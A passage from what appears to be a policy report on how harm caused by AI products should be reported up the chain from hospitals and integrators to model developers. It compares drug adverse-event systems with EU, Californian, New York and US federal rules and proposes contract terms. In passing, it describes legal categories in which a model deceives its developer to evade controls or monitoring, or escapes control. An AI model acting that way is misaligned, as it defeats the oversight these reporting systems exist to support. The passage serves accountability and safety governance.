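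The network could also measure rates of harm. Suppose 50 hospitals count the referrals their scheduling software handled and those that led to no appointment within 30 days. They find 120 lost referrals among 400,000 under one model version (three per 10,000) and 30 among 300,000 under another (one per 10,000). The first version appears to lose referrals at three times the rate of the second. Voluntary complaints could not support this comparison, however many there were. But the hospitals that used the first version might have had worse referral letters, so the developer would still need to test both versions on the same letters.

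Copying Sentinel would take considerable work. Insurers already record drugs and diagnoses in standard codes because they use those codes to pay bills, but there is no code for when software drops a patient from a list. The hospitals would have to agree on a substitute, such as a referral with no appointment, and link it to the integrator's log. Somebody would also have to fund the coordinating centre, as the FDA does for Sentinel.

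Each customer should also be able to withhold very small totals, since a single match for a rare disease could identify a patient. This is dangerous in searches for misuse, because a customer preparing an attack would report zero matches. Such searches would have to run where the customer can't change the result. Sentinel's partners have little reason to cheat, since the FDA asks about the manufacturers' drugs, not the partners' own conduct.

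### Separating harm from exposure in AI incidents

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on frontier AI in September 2024. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends adverse event reporting as a way to learn what AI models do after release. It argues that even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious harm, so governments need to find out which harms occur. Existing regulators could then act on many of them without new powers, and the cases that no regulator could handle would show lawmakers where the gaps in regulation are.

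This is a strong argument for collecting reports, but the developer also needs a copy of each one. A health regulator could order the hospital to stop using the scheduling product, but it could not correct the model.

Two papers from 2026 borrow methods from public health to interpret such reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely the AI is used (the exposure), and how often its use causes harm, so a rising count could come from any of the three.

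The analyst begins with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. For a scheduling product, the question could be how many of the referrals it handles each quarter lead to no appointment. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods.

Suppose the product lost 100 referrals out of a million last year and 150 out of two million this year. Harm rose by half but exposure doubled, so the rate fell from 1 to 0.75 per 10,000. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend "mitigating", because more people are exposed but each use is safer. They would call it "escalating" if both exposure and the rate rose, "concentrating" if exposure fell while the rate rose, and "receding" if both fell.

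Each estimate can be based on direct measurement, a combination of indirect measures, or expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the paper advises giving no estimate. That advice is useful for a developer under pressure to publish a number.

The paper's study of chatbots and self-harm shows that a raw count of incidents can mean little. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one person each, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most of those cases came from a few entries that each covered many people, including one about an OpenAI statement on its users. Three of the other entries described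 safety tests, in which nobody was at risk. The increase was sixfold counting entries and more than five-thousandfold counting cases, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

Trends are more reliable than totals because comparing two periods cancels out biases that stay the same. This doesn't work if the bias changes. If publicity raises the share of cases people report from 6% to 12%, recorded harm doubles even though the model hasn't changed.

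*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on self-driving cars, for which good data exist. California requires companies that test such cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records how many miles the cars drive. The researchers compared these records with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025. Incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in the news-based data, and more than half of the months had no incident.

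The paper proposes six phases for a type of harm, from no known cases through rapid growth to rare and well controlled. It concludes that statistical models can't reliably assign the phase by themselves and that a panel of experts should decide with the models' help. Its second case, deepfakes, has no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers used the number of "stars" programmers had given popular deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars indicate programmers' interest, which may have little to do with how many deepfakes criminals make.

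Hosts could supply much better exposure data for frontier models than is available for drugs, because they already count requests for billing. A host could report the monthly total for each model version without revealing the content of any request. The total would be only a rough measure of exposure, since one request might draft a birthday message and another might shorten a waiting list of 5,000 patients. The integrator would have to report what the requests were for.

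### How well the template fits AI models

The low threshold for reporting adverse drug events would also work well for AI models. A hospital that had to prove the model caused a missed scan would almost never report, because it doesn't hold the logs that contain the proof. Four basic facts and a suspicion are enough to start an inquiry, provided the law doesn't treat a report as an admission of fault. The duty to follow up on reports also applies to AI, as does the principle that a developer can't escape responsibility by hiring someone else to receive its complaints.

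Deciding which reports are urgent is harder. The US rule gives priority to unexpected events, which works because every drug's label lists its known reactions. No comparable list covers everything a general-purpose model may do wrong in a hospital, a bank or a school. Until developers publish lists of known faults for particular uses, the European approach of reporting every serious case quickly is more practical.

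Drugs also have a trained person between them and the patient. The doctor and pharmacist know what the patient took and have learned to suspect it when something goes wrong. The hospital's booking clerk may not know that the calendar uses an AI model, and a person using an app at home has no professional to ask. A deployer can partly make up for this by appointing someone who knows which of its products contain a model and who receives staff complaints. Consumer products would need a report button that records the technical details automatically.

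A medicine stays the same from one day to the next, and analysts can use lot numbers to isolate a bad batch. An AI product's behaviour depends on the model version, the integrator's instructions, and the connected tools and documents, and an integrator can change any of these overnight. Reports from January may therefore describe a product that has changed by March. Analysts can account for these changes if each report includes a version and a date, but they will often have too few reports per version to calculate a meaningful ratio.

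Drug reporting covers some misuse. The US definition of an adverse event includes overdose and abuse, and a person who abuses a medicine may end up in a hospital where somebody reports it. But a criminal who uses a model to write fraudulent emails harms other people and has a reason to hide it. The victims can report the fraud, but they cannot tell which model wrote the emails. Incident reports are therefore a poor way to find misuse of models, so developers and hosts need classifiers and user identifiers to detect it.

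Hostile reporters are another risk. In the worked example, a competitor could have created the entire signal by inventing 20 reports of liver failure, and a language model could write 20 convincing and different accounts in a minute. Checking that the patient and reporter exist makes this harder. Unlike a drug maker, the integrator of an AI product could also check whether the reference number on a report matches a real output in its log.

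Finally, the drug system depends on the regulator's power over the manufacturer, which can lose its right to sell the drug if it ignores reports. A developer has no such authority over a hospital. It could cut off a hospital that reports late, but withdrawing the model could harm more patients than the delay did.

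## What the law requires each party to report, and when

Unlike the rules for drug distributors, the main European and American AI laws don't require a host or an integrator to pass reports of harm to the developer. Most require one company to report to a government. Only one rule makes a customer report to its supplier, and it usually requires reports to go only as far as the integrator.

The table lists the duties as they stood in early December 2026.

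| Rule | Who must report | Event | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Provider of the system, usually the integrator; then any importer or distributor, and the authorities | Immediately | From December 2027 for most systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | Little effect before December 2027 |
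| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | The state | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
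| US federal contract clause 552.239-7001 | Contractor | Material violation of the clause | Contracting officer | 72 hours | In use for new contracts |

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, a missed scan that let a tumour grow could qualify even though the scheduling product only produced a list of names.

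The hospital would probably still have no duty to report it. Articles 26, 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. In health care, these uses include emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public services, but not ordinary appointment booking. The scheduling product would be covered only if it made such decisions or counted as a medical device. Medical devices have their own reporting rules for injuries.

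Suppose the same software firm also sells an emergency triage product built on the same model. The product tells a man with stroke symptoms to wait, and he dies. Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to inform the provider immediately, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products. The provider here is the software firm, because it puts the triage product on the market under its own name. The hospital doesn't have to tell the company that trained the model.

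Article 72 requires the firm to collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its life, including data that deployers supply. Article 73 requires it to report the death to the authority as soon as it establishes or suspects a causal link, and within ten days. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The firm may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes.

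These periods start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On a strict reading, the firm's period starts as soon as the hospital knows, just as a drug manufacturer's starts as soon as its call centre knows. On a looser reading, the hospital's awareness matters only when the hospital can't reach the firm and has to report in its place. It is safer for the firm to plan for the strict reading.

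Running the model does not by itself give the cloud company a reporting duty in this chain. It would have one if, for example, it also distributed the triage product or sold it under its own name.

A deployer can also become a provider. If the hospital started using a general-purpose chatbot for triage, Article 25 would treat it as the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital would then report to the authority itself, with no separate provider to inform.

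Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including general-purpose models. The agreement must give the provider the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply with the Act. This moves information from developer to integrator. But a firm investigating a death may have to ask its supplier why the model gave a particular answer, which will alert the supplier to the incident. If the firm bought the model through a cloud company, the cloud company may not pass the question on to the developer.

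The Act also requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A hospital that discovered a problem after six weeks would still have the logs as evidence, although Article 26 doesn't require it to share them with the developer.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. For the uses the Act lists, such as employment and law enforcement, these duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law have until August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendments also expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI.

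Hospitals therefore have no duty yet under Article 26 to inform providers. Lawyers may disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 formally start to apply, because they are in a different chapter from Articles 25 and 26. This matters little before December 2027, because Articles 72 and 73 cover only high-risk systems. Systems already on the market by then will generally remain exempt until their providers significantly change the design.

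Model developers' duties have applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not postpone them. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

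### What model developers must find out

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations falls into this category. Developers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must therefore seek out information about incidents, but the article gives them no right to demand it from a host, an integrator or a deployer.

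The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail. It is voluntary, and most of the large Western developers have signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories agree to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases. They also agree to make it easier for integrators, users and others to report incidents to the developer or directly to the authorities, but integrators are not obliged to use these channels.

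Under the Code, the developer must submit an initial report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

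These deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. If the hospital and the software firm investigate the triage death for three months without telling the developer, the developer isn't late. The Code therefore doesn't hold a developer responsible for delays it couldn't prevent, but the deadlines also give the developer no reason to find out sooner.

A developer depends on others for much of the information in an incident report. The Code calls for the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and an analysis of the cause, including the relevant inputs, outputs and failed safeguards. In the triage case, the hospital and the software firm hold most of this information. The Code lets a developer report what it has and fill the gaps later.

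The Commission issued a draft incident report template for providers of high-risk systems in September 2025 and a template for developers of models with systemic risk that November. Both are designed for reports to an authority, and the Commission has not provided a form for a hospital or a software firm to report to a developer. A developer can still use the second template as a checklist for what to request from its customers.

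### California and New York

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report four classes of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
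- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which the model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

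The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to inform a suitable authority, such as the police. The Office of Emergency Services must also give the public a way to report incidents, so a hospital employee could contact the state directly. The state doesn't have to forward that report to the developer.

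The high thresholds limit which incidents must be reported. The missed scan would not qualify, because a patient was hurt but nobody lost control of the model. A fraud that used a model to steal $40 million would not qualify either. If thieves stole a model's weights and nobody was injured, a signatory of the EU Code would have to report the theft within five days, but California law would not yet require a report.

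California's threshold reduces the developer's dependence on others, because journalists would probably report an event that killed 50 people, and the developer is best placed to notice a model that deceives it. But the news reports might not mention that a model was involved, and if the model ran on someone else's computers, the developer would need the host's records to find out what the model had done.

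New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring its definitions close to California's. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The amended law also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

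A developer active in both states will probably follow the New York deadline for all its reports. That leaves less time to collect evidence from a cloud company and an integrator, and neither state requires those companies to answer the developer's questions. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for a repeat violation. Neither law penalizes a host for staying silent.

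### The US government's contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the US government. Its clause 552.239-7001 covers contracts under which a large language model (LLM) handles government data. GSA wrote two drafts of the clause in 2026 before finalizing it.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made the contractor responsible for every "service provider", defined as any outside company that directly or indirectly provides, operates or licenses the AI system. The contractor or service provider had to notify both the contracting officer (the official in charge of the contract) and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident. It also had to send daily updates until it resolved the incident, and keep the relevant logs for at least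 90 days.

The draft took its definition of an incident from federal information security law. The definition covers events that endanger information or computer systems, and violations of law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. It could include an employee using the model to write malware. It would probably not include the model giving a citizen the wrong appeal deadline, because nobody had broken into anything or violated a policy.

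The June draft replaced the single "service provider" with four roles, which were LLM developer, LLM system operator, LLM system integrator and LLM service provider. Each role had its own flow-down clause, with duties that matched its function (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The duty to report incidents within 72 hours stayed the same. GSA removed a provision in the March version that would have barred the AI system from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. That provision could have stopped a developer from blocking misuse that its own terms prohibit.

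### Industry's objections and the final text

The main objection to the June draft was that it required contractors to impose terms on companies they have no power over. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote that a contractor usually can't "flow up" requirements to the developer of the model it uses. A developer sells to thousands of customers on standard terms and may not know that one of them has a federal contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, another association, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators can't make model providers disclose information or change their terms. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, said the duties for developers of open-weight models were unworkable.

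This objection is convincing when a small software firm buys access from a large developer, but weaker when the government is the buyer, because the developer may not want to lose the government's business.

The Business Software Alliance also wanted the 72 hours to start only once a company had confirmed an incident, and wanted periodic updates instead of daily ones. Fewer updates would leave investigators more time to work. The later start is riskier, because a company could spend weeks confirming an incident while the same fault or attack affected other customers.

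GSA released the final text of its AI acquisition policy at the end of September. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA issued the policy as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, before it took effect on 19 October. GSA still plans a formal rule with another round of public comment.

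The final clause drops the four role definitions. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley, contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM that processes government data as part of the purchase. A company counts as a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had asked for this limit, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

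How the change affects a developer depends on how the contractor accesses its model. If a federal contractor builds a product on Claude through Bedrock and Amazon keeps all the content, the clause would probably cover Amazon but not Anthropic. If the contractor uses Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic handles the data and would probably be covered. A developer therefore has the fewest duties when it sees the least data, but it is also left out of the reporting chain.

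Contractors must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause. They should check the final text for the separate duty to report security incidents, which may have changed since the drafts.

Flow-down may also fail on military orders. The Business Software Alliance points to a law that will bar the Pentagon from requiring a clause in subcontracts for commercial products unless the clause is on a list the Pentagon must publish. The Pentagon buys a great deal through GSA's contracts, so the same integrator might have to bind its suppliers for one agency but not another.

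Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement for the protection of government data (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of it could still keep technology companies out of the government market. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.

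### Where the clause helps a developer and where it blocks one

Suppose a federal agency uses a product built on another company's model to draft letters about benefits, and the model gives people the wrong deadline for an appeal. The March draft would have helped the agency describe the fault by requiring a summary of the system's intermediate steps, a record of which model handled a request, and a way for the agency to "report operational concerns without requiring incident classification". An official could have used that channel even to report an error that a colleague caught before the letter was mailed. But the report would have gone to the contractor, which would not have been required to pass it on to the developer.

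The final clause requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days of a material change that makes the model's outputs less truthful, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. A contractor that doesn't train the model will usually need the developer to warn it of such changes, so it has a reason to stay in touch with the developer and could use the same contact to report faults.

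The limits on data use make this harder. Both drafts made prompts and outputs the government's property and prohibited using them to train or improve a model for other customers. The contractor could use them for technical support, but a developer that received the faulty letter might not be allowed to train its next model on it. The March draft applied the same restriction to feedback that contained government data. The contracting officer could authorise other uses in writing, which would be the safest route for a prompt that reproduces a fault.

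The drafts would also have made it harder to look for misuse. Under the March draft's "eyes off" requirement, people could read government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each access. A reviewer might therefore have needed evidence of an incident before being allowed to read the data containing that evidence. The June draft allowed only companies in its four roles to process government data, which could have excluded an ordinary cloud host or security firm. The Business Software Alliance warned that the data restrictions could make it harder for suppliers to detect security incidents. The final clause gives hosting, support and security companies access, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

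The final clause may restrict even totals. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. A monthly count of flags from one named agency could fit that description, and the isolated site's biology count would. A combined count from several agencies would be less likely to fit.

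A developer can't solve these problems through its standard terms of service, because the clause overrides any conflicting commercial terms. If those terms require customers to send prompts with every complaint and the clause forbids it, the contractor must follow the clause.

### Events that nobody has to report to the developer

The laws mostly don't require anyone to report near misses, so a developer that wants to hear about them generally has to ask. If a nurse notices the triage product's mistake and the patient is unharmed, the EU's definition of a serious incident will usually not apply, because the mistake led to none of the four results. The EU Code covers near-miss data only as part of a report on a serious incident to which the near misses seem connected. California's class for deceptive models comes closest to a near-miss rule, because it can apply even when no one was hurt.

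The widest exclusion is for military and national-security use. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. The AI Act also lets police forces withhold sensitive operational data from the provider. These exclusions cover even faults that aren't secret, such as the date error.

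Many harms are known only to people or organizations with no duty to report them. Under `aws_review`, Amazon's staff might find a customer preparing a cyberattack with Fable 5, but none of these laws requires Amazon to tell Anthropic. A bank's customer who loses money to a fraudulent email has no duty to report it either, nor does the hospital that discovers the missed scan.

The laws for developers can give them a reason not to look for incidents. In California the deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that collects complaints from 20,000 integrators takes on more work and legal risk than one that doesn't. The EU's duty to "keep track of" incidents partly counters this, if the AI Office is willing to ask developers what they did to find out about incidents. The US drug rule on unread website posts addresses the problem more directly.

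A hospital that wants to write to the developer voluntarily must first know whose model the product uses, and Article 26 doesn't require the software firm to tell it. GSA's March draft did better, because it gave contractors 30 days from the award of a contract to disclose every AI system they used to perform it.

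## Writing the reporting agreement and testing that it works

No law requires every company in the chain to tell the developer about harm, so the developer has to get most reports by contract. The cloud and drug arrangements each contain part of what that contract needs.

| Feature | Cloud shared responsibility | Drug adverse-event reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Provider and customer, each for its own tasks | Manufacturer, and the distributor named on the label; US doctors and patients report voluntarily |
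| What triggers a report | Nothing in the division of tasks; separate rules cover security breaches | Suspicion that a medicine harmed somebody |
| Deadline | None in the division of tasks; often 72 hours under the breach rules | Five days from distributor to manufacturer, then 15 days to the regulator for serious, unexpected events |
| Who holds the data | Provider and customer each hold their own logs | Hospitals hold patients' records; manufacturer and regulator hold the reports |
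| Does an outside body receive reports? | Usually only after a security breach | Yes, the regulator |
| What happens when nobody reports | Possibly nothing, because each side may have done its own tasks | The regulator can penalise a company that withholds reports, but doctors and patients still leave most reactions unreported |

The cloud template is the better source for the list of tasks, because a report is useless unless someone has kept the prompt log and recorded the model version. The reporting duty should come from the drug template, which sets a low threshold of evidence, requires middle companies to forward what they hear, and fixes the day from which each deadline runs.

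Private companies can't create their own regulator, but they can send a copy of each serious report to an independent reviewer, who would notice if the developer did nothing about it. The developer can enforce the agreement by restricting access to the model, instead of relying on a regulator's penalties.

In the hospital example, the terms have to appear in all three contracts that link the developer to the hospital.

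### Which events to report

The agreement should cover any serious harm that somebody suspects the product contributed to, even indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems. It gives the example of a system that wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Under the draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. A hospital can't apply that test without the firm's logs, so under the contract, suspicion should be enough to require a report.

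The draft leaves out harm caused by users' own unexpected errors, but a contract should include it. If nurses at six hospitals misread the same kind of answer, the firm can change the wording.

Near misses are harder to define. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Almost any wrong answer from a triage product would qualify. Suppose the product assesses 100,000 patients a month and nurses overrule it 2,000 times. Most of these cases are differences of judgement, but in 40 of them the product had told a patient with an emergency to wait. The firm could report only those 40, in a monthly batch. If 22 of those 40 patients had first complained of dizziness, the developer could look for a fault in how the model handles dizziness before anyone died.

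Some researchers want to make reporting compulsory for every incident and near miss, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could reveal harms that look minor individually but are severe in total, and that it would also burden the people who write and read the reports. Sending reports in a monthly batch, with a narrow definition of what to include, keeps much of the benefit with less work.

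The agreement should include a separate reporting trigger for misuse, because the victim may never contact the firm. The firm should report each account it closes for abuse and each case it finds of the model complying with a request that the developer's terms forbid. Those cases are especially useful because they show where a safeguard failed.

### What a report should contain

The hospital's first report needs only the output's reference number and the four facts that make a drug report valid (patient, reporter, product and event). The firm can then add the prompt, its own software's instructions, the model version, the settings and any connected tools. The host can add its classifier's result.

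Official templates include some of the same fields. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's template for high-risk systems with frameworks from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The table shows their findings beside the fields a developer would need.

| Subject | European Commission | OECD | CSET | Reporting agreement |
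|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Start, end and detection | Timeline | Timeline | Date of the output and date somebody noticed the harm |
| System | Database number, serial or batch number, software version | Context of use, autonomy, interaction with other systems | System cards, model cards and datasheets | Product and output reference; model version from the firm |
| Cause | What went wrong and the likely cause, with more detail later | Direct or contributing cause, including misuse, human error and overreliance | Detailed categories from the start | A suspicion; prompt and output from the firm |
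| Harm | Mainly harm to users | Wider groups, such as children or businesses | Also how often the harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it | What happened, and to whom |

The Commission's gradual approach suits a hospital better than the OECD and CSET frameworks. Those frameworks would give researchers richer data, but a nurse can't say whether a fault lay in the data, the model or the system. The Commission's separate template for developers of general-purpose models is also gradual. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, suggests that this template has a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

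Sidhu and colleagues include that field in their own template, along with a number that links the reports on one incident. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did without explaining why. Hospitals' lawyers should find this last rule easier to accept, since "the product rated the patient as non-urgent" is easier to sign than "the product is defective". But the template appears to make the model's name and version compulsory, so a hospital would have to guess the version. Its section on the system also has no field for the prompt, so an engineer still couldn't reproduce the fault.

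### Deadlines, and a case with dates

Suppose the man with stroke symptoms whom the triage product told to wait survives but never walks again. The hospital notices the harm on 1 March 2028 and tells the software firm the same day. The EU's duties for such systems will apply by then, and serious harm to health must be reported within 15 days. The firm, the cloud company and the developer each take the full five days they are allowed for their part.

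| Date | Day | Event | Days left if the clock started with the hospital | Days left if it starts with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Hospital notices the harm and tells the firm | 15 | Not started |
| 6 March | 5 | Firm tells the cloud company | 10 | Not started |
| 11 March | 10 | Cloud company tells the developer | 5 | 15 |
| 16 March | 15 | Developer finishes its analysis | 0 | 10 |

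The developer learns of the harm on 11 March. If the reporting period began when the hospital learned of it, the developer's analysis takes up all the remaining time, and a one-day delay at the cloud company would make the report late. If the period begins when the developer learns of it, the deadline is 26 March.

Both deadlines could apply to this case. A developer that follows the EU's Code counts from when it becomes aware of the incident. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the firm's deadline may run from when the hospital became aware, which would give the firm until 16 March. The developer's explanation would arrive in time only if it went directly to the firm that day. The firm should therefore file an incomplete report early, which the law allows.

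If the patient had died, the limit would be ten days, and on the stricter reading it would end on the day the developer first heard of the case. For a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the two-day limit would end while the firm still had the report.

It is better to separate the notice from the evidence than to shorten each step to one day, because the firm may need five days to find the right prompt. The hospital sends the four facts to all three companies on 1 March, and the firm sends the prompt directly to the developer by 6 March. The developer then has ten days to analyse the fault, even under the stricter deadline.

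The hospital also needs a deadline. The Commission's draft interprets the deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" to mean within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident, and the contract can use the same period.

### Contacts, logs and flow-down

Each party should name a contact and a deputy, give a telephone number that someone answers at weekends, and acknowledge every report within a day. Under the European Commission's draft, a deployer may treat a provider that hasn't answered within 24 hours as unreachable, and must then take over the provider's reporting duties. A contract could add a milder consequence for missing the same deadline by letting the reporter go straight to the next company in the chain.

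Evidence can also be lost when a notice is slow. Suppose the cloud company keeps prompts for 30 days and the hospital notices the harm 27 days after the faulty output. If the hospital notifies the cloud company directly that day, the company can still save the prompt. If the notice goes through the firm and arrives five days later, the cloud company will have deleted the prompt two days earlier.

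Every party should preserve its records of the relevant exchange as soon as it receives a notice. The records should include the firm's instructions to the model and the settings in force at the time, which the firm may otherwise overwrite in its next update. Under the Commission's draft, a provider may not alter the system during its investigation before telling the authorities, and changing log files or disabling monitoring tools can count as altering it. Signatories of the EU's Code keep their incident documentation for at least five years. Where a customer has zero data retention, the host has no records to preserve, so the firm or the hospital must keep its own copy from the start.

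A flow-down clause must pass these duties to the next party and remove any promise of secrecy that conflicts with them. Pratt and Tanjaya list contractual barriers among the obstacles to sharing data after deployment. If the firm has promised the hospital never to disclose its data, it can't send the developer a prompt without breaking that promise. The hospital's contract should let the firm disclose evidence of an incident after removing patients' names.

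Companies renew their contracts at different times, so it may take years before every contract in the chain includes the reporting terms. Until then, the developer can accept reports that anyone sends to a public address. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six describe a reporting channel.

### Protection for reporters, and what they get back

The contracts should state that a report is not an admission of fault. According to act legal, the Commission takes this position on reports from model developers, though it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. The developer should also promise not to suspend an integrator merely for reporting that one of its users abused the model, and to keep reports away from its sales staff and any team that builds a competing product.

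Individual employees need protection too. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* forbids a developer from retaliating against people who learn of systemic risks through work for that developer and inform the authorities. This rule does not protect an engineer at the software firm who writes to the developer, so the firm's contract has to forbid retaliation separately. None of these protections should extend to a party that knowingly falsifies a report or deletes evidence.

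Developers already collect feedback through forms, email addresses and online communities, but Pratt and Tanjaya found that they disclose little about how they respond. A hospital that never hears back will probably stop reporting. The developer should tell the hospital and the firm whether it reproduced the fault within five days of receiving the prompt, and suggest a workaround if it has one. If it did not reproduce the fault, the firm knows to examine its own software.

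The developer should warn other integrators that use the same version, and keep a list of known faults for each type of use. Hospitals could check the list as a pharmacist checks a drug's label.

### The right to restrict or withdraw the model

Some faults are too dangerous to leave in place while the developer trains a replacement. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) recommends that developers plan restrictions for such cases in advance and get customers to agree to them by contract. It adapts methods from cybersecurity and divides the possible restrictions into five types. The right-hand column applies each type to the triage product.

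| What the developer restricts | Example from *Deployment corrections* | Use in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block some users, or admit only approved ones | Keep the service only for hospitals where a nurse checks every result |
| Frequency | Limit prompts per hour | Little use, since one wrong answer can do the harm |
| Capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs | Block any advice to wait when the patient reports stroke symptoms |
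| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Forbid triage but allow the model to draft letters |
| The whole model | Withdraw it from the market | Stop every product that uses this version |

Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself hurt patients. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts for safety-critical uses to require a fallback, which could be an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want developers to warn these customers first. The hospital has to practise switching to its fallback, because a department that has reduced its triage staff can't return to manual triage within an hour.

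Promises about service can make the developer hesitate to withdraw a model. A guarantee of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so a two-day withdrawal would breach it. The paper recommends an exception for emergencies, to avoid pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model. Customers could receive credits for the lost time. A cautious developer may still lose business to a competitor that leaves a similar fault in place. The paper suggests that developers could pool such losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs.

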